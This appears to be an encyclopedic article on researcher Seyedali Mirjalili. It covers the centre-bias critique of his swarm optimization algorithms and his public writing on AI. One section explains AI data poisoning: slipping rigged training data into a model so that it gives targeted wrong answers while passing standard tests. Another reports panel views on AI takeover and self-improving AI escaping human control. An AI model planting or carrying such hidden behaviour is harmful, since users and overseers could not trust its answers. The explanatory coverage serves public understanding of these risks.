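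Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, turned that remedy into a test for centre bias. Using programs from the MEALPY library and MathWorks, he ran 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022 on 13 standard functions with 30 variables each. The original GWO and WOA papers had used the same 13 functions to test those algorithms. Eight have their lowest point at exactly zero, four have it close by, and one has it far away.

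Kůdela ran each method 20 times on each function, with at most 50,000 evaluations of the objective function per run. He then shifted each function by 10% of its range and repeated the runs. On a range from −100 to 100, for instance, this moved the solution by 20 on every axis. For each function, he divided the average error on the shifted version by the average error on the original, then took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios.

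An unbiased method should have a ratio of about 1, because the shifted problem is hardly any harder. Kůdela counted any ratio above 10 as centre bias. He treated every error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸, which keeps the ratios from growing without limit, but a method whose error rises from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01 still has a ratio of a million.

Forty-seven of the 90 methods failed. The table gives scores for PSO, differential evolution and some methods that Mirjalili wrote or co-wrote.

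| Method | Year | Score | Centre bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic optimization | 2021 | 10,100,000,000 | yes |
| GWO | 2014 | 889,000 | yes |
| Harris hawks | 2019 | 162,000 | yes |
| Sine cosine | 2016 | 11,800 | yes |
| WOA | 2016 | 1,870 | yes |
| Dragonfly | 2016 | 662 | yes |
| Salp swarm | 2017 | 22.8 | yes |
| Multi-verse | 2016 | 1.75 | no |
| Ant lion | 2015 | 1.44 | no |
| PSO | 1995 | 0.97 | no |
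| Differential evolution | 1997 | 0.97 | no |
| Moth-flame | 2015 | 0.17 | no |

The results fit the formulas. Moth-flame uses the plain distance between a candidate and its target, with no random factor on the position, and it passes the test. WOA uses the plain distance in its spiral, which makes up half of its moves, and this is probably one reason it scores so much lower than GWO.

Kůdela writes that most researchers behind the biased methods have only one or two, but he holds three of them, Mirjalili, Gandomi and Heidari, "collectively responsible" for 20 of the 47. That total is for all three. In Kůdela's reference list, Mirjalili is an author of 16 of the 90 methods, of which 12 failed and four passed. Only 15 of the failed methods have any of the three as an author, so Kůdela may also have counted methods by their close collaborators.

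Kůdela found two biased methods older than GWO, from 2012 and 2013, but GWO became extremely influential. He thinks the field's failure to spot the defect early is one of the root causes of the problem's spread.

Kůdela's test compares each method's results on the original functions with its own results on shifted ones. GWO's score of 889,000 means that its results on the original functions are no guide to how it does elsewhere, but it doesn't mean that PSO would beat GWO on the shifted ones. Passing the test doesn't make a method good either. Moth-flame and ant lion passed, but Kůdela advises against them because they are so similar to older methods. His conclusion that biased methods can't be considered efficient goes further than the ratios alone support.

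More direct evidence comes from a comparison of optimizers for building design, *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026). Harris hawks optimization, which Mirjalili co-developed, ranked first on centred test functions with 30 variables. It came last when the researchers shifted and rotated the same functions, and it ranked in the lower half on three engineering problems. An engineer who relied on the centred tests would have chosen the wrong method. The result applies only to Harris hawks. GWO and WOA did about as well as their rivals on the engineering problems in their original papers.

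### The no-free-lunch argument

Mirjalili's main published argument for creating new algorithms rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997. They showed that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible objective function, so a method that beats another on some functions must lose to it on others. The GWO paper cites this as a motive, and in the ant lion paper Mirjalili writes that the theorem "allows researchers to propose new algorithms".

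Camacho-Villalón and colleagues answer that the no free lunch theorems concern finite search spaces and don't hold for continuous problems, which the grey wolf and ant lion optimizers are meant to solve. They add that averaging over all possible functions is unrealistic, and that better methods should come from understanding the strengths and weaknesses of existing ones.

Even where the theorems hold, they give little support to any one new algorithm. They apply to GWO as much as to PSO, so averaged over all possible functions, GWO would do no better than random guessing. To justify a new method, its designers need to identify a kind of problem that it handles better and explain why.

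### Replies and independent studies

Mirjalili does not appear to have published a direct reply to either criticism. He did co-write *GGWO* (Nadimi-Shahraki, Taghian and colleagues, 2022), which states that GWO puts too much pressure on candidates to follow the leaders and keeps too little variety in the swarm, so it settles too early. The paper offers an improved version. This problem is close to the critics' complaint that GWO attracts the entire swarm to the same three solutions, but it is separate from centre bias.

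Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* that it is counterproductive to dismiss a metaphor-based method because of how its authors present it. They ran 294 implementations on 24 functions with 2 to 20 variables, in 1.4 million runs. Some did consistently worse than random search, and others beat several well-established methods. Cuckoo search did especially well, although Camacho-Villalón and colleagues had already shown it to be a reformulated evolution strategy, so a method can perform well without being new.

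Vermetten and colleagues also found that programs with the same name can behave very differently, which is a reason for some caution about any single score in Kůdela's table. Mirjalili co-wrote the papers introducing EvoloPy and MEALPY, two of the four main libraries Vermetten's team used. Kůdela also took programs from MEALPY, so Mirjalili has helped make this kind of scrutiny easier.

Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, object to claims that "algorithm A is B" made without experiments. They agree with much of the theoretical criticism but say the situation is "not so black and white". They count two algorithms as equivalent only if their results and the paths of their candidate solutions differ by less than 1% on a similarity measure. Their program starts both algorithms from the same positions and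 searches for settings that make one reproduce the other.

They found such equivalence hard to demonstrate, even for a simplified PSO and a simplified firefly algorithm whose formulas are the same after some rearranging. The standard is therefore too strict to show that other algorithms weren't copied.

Cenikj, Petelin and Eftimov (2025) statistically compared 114 algorithms from MEALPY. They pooled the solutions that two algorithms had visited and used a test based on which solutions lie next to each other. If the two sets are thoroughly mixed, the algorithms search in similar ways.

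None of this work changes the conclusion about GWO or WOA. Fister and colleagues tested PSO, firefly and bat algorithms, but not Mirjalili's. Even a clear difference in behavior wouldn't show that the underlying ideas were new, because a small change to a formula can alter the path of every candidate solution.

Newer algorithms are now accused of copying GWO and WOA. *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024* (2025) lists the two, along with PSO, as the most imitated approaches. Its evidence is thin because several of the matches rest on shared themes, such as "hunting strategies," rather than shared formulas.

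### Journal policies

In the open letter *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action*, Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues (2021) asked journal editors to publish new metaphor-based methods only if their authors use standard optimization terms, show that the method brings new and useful concepts, give a scientific reason for the metaphor, and compare the method fairly with the best existing ones. More than 90 researchers signed, including Doerr and Bäck, who co-wrote the 2024 benchmark, so researchers can evidently support stricter rules without rejecting every existing method.

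The letter is about the field in general and doesn't single out Mirjalili. Three journals already had similar policies: the *Journal of Heuristics* from 2015, *Swarm Intelligence*, which Dorigo edited, from 2016, and *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization*. Vermetten and colleagues add the *Evolutionary Computation Journal* to the list and say adoption has been slow.

The policies haven't stopped researchers from publishing new metaphor-based algorithms. Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) still count inadequate benchmarking and proposals justified only by their metaphor among the field's main problems. In their 2026 comment *Beyond metaphors*, Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo put the number of published metaphor-based algorithms at over 500 and concede that the letter failed to reverse the trend. They now want researchers to stop designing such methods by hand.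 Instead, software would assemble metaheuristics from tested components and tune them automatically, and large language models could write new ones.

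## Interviews and articles on AI for the general public

Mirjalili's public commentary is mostly about chatbots, the dangers of AI and its everyday uses, and seldom about the swarm algorithms he is known for. His early media appearances were mainly interviews. Since April 2023 he has also written for The Conversation.

### From research rankings to television

One of Mirjalili's early explanations of his research appears in Torrens University's *How AI research can transform the world*, an article promoting a podcast from when he was an associate professor. He compares a delivery truck to an ant. Ants gradually settle on a path between their nest and food, and a program can copy this process to find a truck route that saves fuel. The method resembles Dorigo's ant colony optimization. The university says Mirjalili's research helped companies in countries including India, Egypt and Jordan.

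Mirjalili gained wider attention through citation rankings in the national newspaper The Australian, whose Research 2023 magazine named him the world's top AI researcher. An article listed on his website is headlined "Future of AI 'more R2-D2 than Terminator'". Its introduction mentions the ranking and describes him as confident that robots "won't take our jobs or kill us". In Torrens University's announcement of the ranking, he said that AI could make food and services much cheaper and create new jobs. The announcement refers to 2022 as the current year, so the ranking probably came out around the time of ChatGPT's release that November.

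In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. ABC News interviewed Mirjalili about the letter, and Channel 10 interviewed him about AI in education and AI's risks to humanity.

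Reporters have since asked him about many other subjects. His website lists stories about Uber's surge pricing during a Sydney train failure and a supermarket product description that looked like ChatGPT output. Torrens University also lists a television report on "AI factories" and a TEDx talk, *How AI can learn from animal behavior*, which is much closer to his area of expertise.

### The six-month pause

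Mirjalili shared the concerns in the letter but thought stopping AI development wasn't feasible. According to the summary on his website, he wanted governments and other decision-makers to work together on rules that would reduce the risks and preserve the benefits. He also saw a growing need for AI systems that can tell real content from AI-generated content. He hoped that AI would help with climate change and poverty, and that more efficient work would leave people more time for creativity and fun.

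The summary gives no reason why a pause wouldn't be feasible. The usual argument is that any company or country that stops will fall behind those that don't. But strict regulation has the same problem if only some countries adopt it.

The letter also called for both regulation and a pause. It called on developers to use the six months to agree on safety rules, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers wouldn't stop voluntarily. Mirjalili's position therefore depends on whether good rules can be ready in time while development continues.

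### Writing for The Conversation

Academics write the articles in The Conversation, journalists edit them, and other outlets can republish them for free under a Creative Commons license. Authors disclose funding that might affect their judgment. On a 2025 panel about AI risk, for example, one contributor disclosed a past research grant from OpenAI, while Mirjalili had nothing to declare.

Free republishing can make one article look like several. Mirjalili's 2026 article on a trial of AI-powered traffic lights also appeared on a New Zealand news site and on Switzer, an Australian finance site. The university lists it under a title that describes the trial as "a test for who gets priority on public roads". Switzer used the headline "AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you", although the trial covers only one intersection.

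Torrens University lists eight pieces by Mirjalili in The Conversation. The earliest is the April 2023 panel on human-level AI, and the latest is the traffic-light article.

| Date | Subject | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Human-level AI | panel of five |
| July 2023 | Mistakes by image generators | article |
| August 2024 | Meta's "open" model | article |
| August 2024 | AI and environmental problems | article |
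| October 2025 | Existential risk | panel of five |
| October 2025 | Data poisoning | article, sole author |
| June 2026 | AI's use of resources | article |
| July 2026 | AI traffic lights | article, sole author |

The university's list has no author names, so Mirjalili may have had co-authors on the other four articles.

The Meta article followed the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but Meta didn't publish the training data. This is probably why the title has "open" in quotation marks.

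### Human-level AI

In The Conversation's *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?* (2023), five researchers all said that AI would eventually become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task a human can.

In his answer, which ScienceAlert republished under his name, Mirjalili pointed out that many people had once believed only humans could play computer games, recognize images or create content, and that technology had proved them wrong. He wrote that better algorithms, more data and more computing power had since brought further advances, and that if the trend continued, more general AI was "no longer a possibility, but a certainty of the future".

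Mirjalili accepted that AI had made less progress on tasks that need intuition, empathy or creativity, but expected better algorithms to solve this. He predicted that a "snowball effect" would follow, in which AI systems would improve themselves with little or no human involvement.

The history he describes is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular task will always need a human. It doesn't make AGI certain, because success at many tasks doesn't guarantee success at all of them. He also gave no date for his prediction, so it can't be proven wrong.

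Marcel Scharth, another panelist, had a stronger argument. Human brains show that the laws of physics allow flexible intelligence, and Scharth saw no fundamental reason machines couldn't do the same computations. Scharth thought AGI was likely but its timing highly uncertain, and found a 2022 survey's estimate of a 50% chance by 2059 plausible. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much closer.

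The panelists also disagreed about what was holding AI back. Dana Rezazadegan thought quantum computing would largely decide how smart AI became, while Mirjalili expected progress to come from algorithms. The large advances after 2023 came on ordinary computer chips, which so far supports Mirjalili's view.

### Existential risk

Two and a half years later, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) presented five separate answers to that question. Mirjalili and Niusha Shafiabady said yes, while Aaron Snoswell, Sarah Vivienne Bentley and Simon Coghlan said no.

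Mirjalili was "more concerned humans will use AI to destroy civilisation" than that AI would destroy it by taking over. He saw militarization and pervasive surveillance as the clearest path to disaster. He argued that putting AI into weapons would reduce human control and lead to an arms race, and that mismanaging AI's role in national security could start a world war. He didn't explain how surveillance would threaten civilization, though some definitions of existential risk include permanent tyranny, which surveillance could help maintain.

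Mirjalili's main remedy was to sort AI systems by risk, limit their use in defense, and require human oversight where the risk is high. He also wanted developers to test systems at every step, keep them under human control, and align their objectives with human values. He added that AI should represent the world accurately, without bias or an agenda.

Those who answered no mainly argued that current AI is too limited. Snoswell called today's systems "stochastic parrots", a common term for programs that produce likely-sounding text without understanding it. Coghlan argued that large language models can't reliably understand logic, facts or concepts, and saw little evidence that superintelligent AI was coming soon. This argument is weaker now than in 2025 because large language models have since solved major open problems in mathematics.

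Bentley instead argued that any threat comes from humans, because people write the code, fund the development and make the rules. Snoswell likewise traced all AI risks to human choices. Mirjalili also blamed humans, but answered yes because he counts a catastrophe that people cause with AI as a risk from AI. The three-to-two vote makes the panel look more divided than it was. Even Shafiabady, who also answered yes, first cited large-scale misuse, then added that more capable AI could erode human control.

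Mirjalili's remedies are hard to reconcile with his view of the pause letter. In 2023 he thought stopping AI development wasn't feasible, but in 2025 he called for "globally enforced guardrails". Limits on military AI may be harder to enforce than a pause, because many governments run secret weapons programs, while only a few companies can train the largest models, and they need huge data centers to do it. His short answer doesn't address enforcement, and international security is far from his research.

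### Did Mirjalili change his mind?

The "R2-D2" headline and the 2025 "yes" mostly concern different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. The newspaper article was about whether robots would kill us or take our jobs. The panel's question was broad enough to include people using AI to destroy civilization, which was the danger Mirjalili chose. He still considered an AI takeover the smaller worry.

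Mirjalili had also accepted that AI carried serious risks by spring 2023, when he agreed with the concerns in the pause letter. He was already hopeful about AI's benefits and supported regulation.

Mirjalili's emphasis changed from AI as a "force for good", the theme of the earlier coverage, to warnings in 2025 of an arms race and a world war. If armies give AI control over weapons, robots may well kill people, even if humans started the war. The evidence suggests that he became more worried about misuse, but not that he came to expect machines to turn on humanity by themselves.

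In 2023, Mirjalili predicted that AI would eventually improve itself with almost no human involvement. People who fear an AI takeover often start from the same prediction, since humans might be unable to control a system that keeps making itself more capable. Mirjalili hasn't explained in either panel why he shares their prediction but worries less about a takeover.

### Why image generators couldn't spell or count

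In July 2023, the best-known image generators could produce convincing landscapes but often misspelled shop signs or drew hands with six fingers. The article in The Conversation attributed these mistakes to how the programs learn.

The article gave too little training data as the main reason for image generators' bad spelling. These programs learn associations between words and shapes from a huge collection of pictures. Two lines that meet at a point, for instance, might be the tip of a pencil or the roof of a house. A slightly crooked roof still looks like a roof, but one wrong stroke can make a word look wrong. Letters also come in many styles and almost endless combinations, and the programs did not understand what they meant.

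The program had difficulty generating hands because they are often small in photographs, partly hidden or holding something. It could also produce five apples when asked for four, because pictures of apples show different quantities and the program had no clear concept of "four" to apply to them.

The generators spelled poorly partly because they lacked data. Many also processed the user's request as whole words or word fragments, which gave them little direct information about individual letters.

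The article's account of what image generators can't do is now out of date. It expected future generators to do much better, and they have. GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI released in March 2025, could produce menus and signs with readable text, and OpenAI said it could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture. Leading generators now usually get short texts, hands and small numbers of objects right, though dense small print and large counts are harder.

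### Data poisoning

In *What is AI poisoning?*, Mirjalili (2025) defines poisoning as deliberately teaching an AI model wrong lessons. He compares it to slipping a few rigged flashcards into a student's pile. The student learns them along with the rest and later gives wrong answers in good faith.

Attackers can tamper with a model's training data or alter the model after training. Some want it to give a particular wrong response and leave its other behavior unchanged, which makes the attack hard to notice. Others want to make the model worse in general, for example by filling the web with false claims that developers may later collect as training data.

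His main evidence is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which found that as few as 250 malicious files among millions could poison a model. That study tested a simple attack that made fairly small models produce gibberish, so it doesn't show that subtler or more harmful behavior would be as easy to plant.

He also cites a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, but they scored as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the original data.

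Mirjalili also mentions a bug that exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and account data in March 2023, though it was unrelated to poisoning. He adds that some artists poison their own images to protect them from companies that copy their work without permission. He doesn't specialize in language-model security, and the article covers only other people's experiments.

### AI's use of resources

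The June 2026 article opens by asking how we would react if someone used a large truck to deliver one envelope across the street. *Your AI habit is wasting precious resources* (Pam, 2026) reproduces this opening. The article argues that using a powerful chatbot to polish a simple sentence likewise works but is wasteful. One request makes little difference to the planet, but millions of unnecessary ones add up.

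The article advises people to use the right amount of AI for the task rather than give it up. This idea is familiar in optimization, where a method is better if it finds an equally good answer with less computation.

### Traffic lights

Of the eight articles, the one on traffic lights is the closest to Mirjalili's research, since setting signal times is an optimization problem. The City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, planned to try Australia's first AI-powered traffic lights at an intersection in the suburb of Petrie later in 2026. In *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*, Mirjalili (2026) compares a conventional light to a kitchen timer with a few settings, and an AI light to a referee who watches the intersection and adjusts the timing.

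AI that controls traffic lights can combine live sensor data with past traffic patterns, weather and information about major events. It might then give a busy road more green time or let a bus go first. Mirjalili cites a pilot in Pittsburgh that cut travel time by 25%, waiting time by 40% and estimated emissions by more than 20%. These totals don't show who benefited, since drivers could save time overall even if pedestrians waited longer.

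Mirjalili's main point is that someone has to decide whose time matters most. In his research, this is called choosing the objective function. Suppose a bus with 40 people is waiting on one road and ten cars with one person each on the other. Whichever road goes second waits an extra 30 seconds.

| Who goes first | Extra waiting, counted by vehicle | Extra waiting, counted by person |
| --- | --- | --- |
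| Cars | 30 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| Bus | 300 seconds | 300 seconds |

A program that minimizes total waiting time for vehicles will let the cars go first, while one that minimizes it for people will let the bus go first. Both use the same data and find the best answer to the problem they were given. Better sensors or a better algorithm wouldn't determine which program the council should use.

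Mirjalili argues that if traffic lights always give cars priority, more people may keep driving, so the traffic light becomes "a quiet urban planner". He wants councils to set their goals before they turn to the technology. Safety might come first near a school, and public transport on a busy bus route. He also wants councils to tell residents what data they collect, how they test the system and who is responsible if it fails.

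Mirjalili is also concerned about hacking. He describes American researchers who studied a network of 100 traffic lights and showed at real intersections that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. The danger comes from connecting lights to a network, so it isn't limited to AI. He recommends regular security tests, a backup mode that returns the lights to fixed timing, and human operators who can take over in an emergency.
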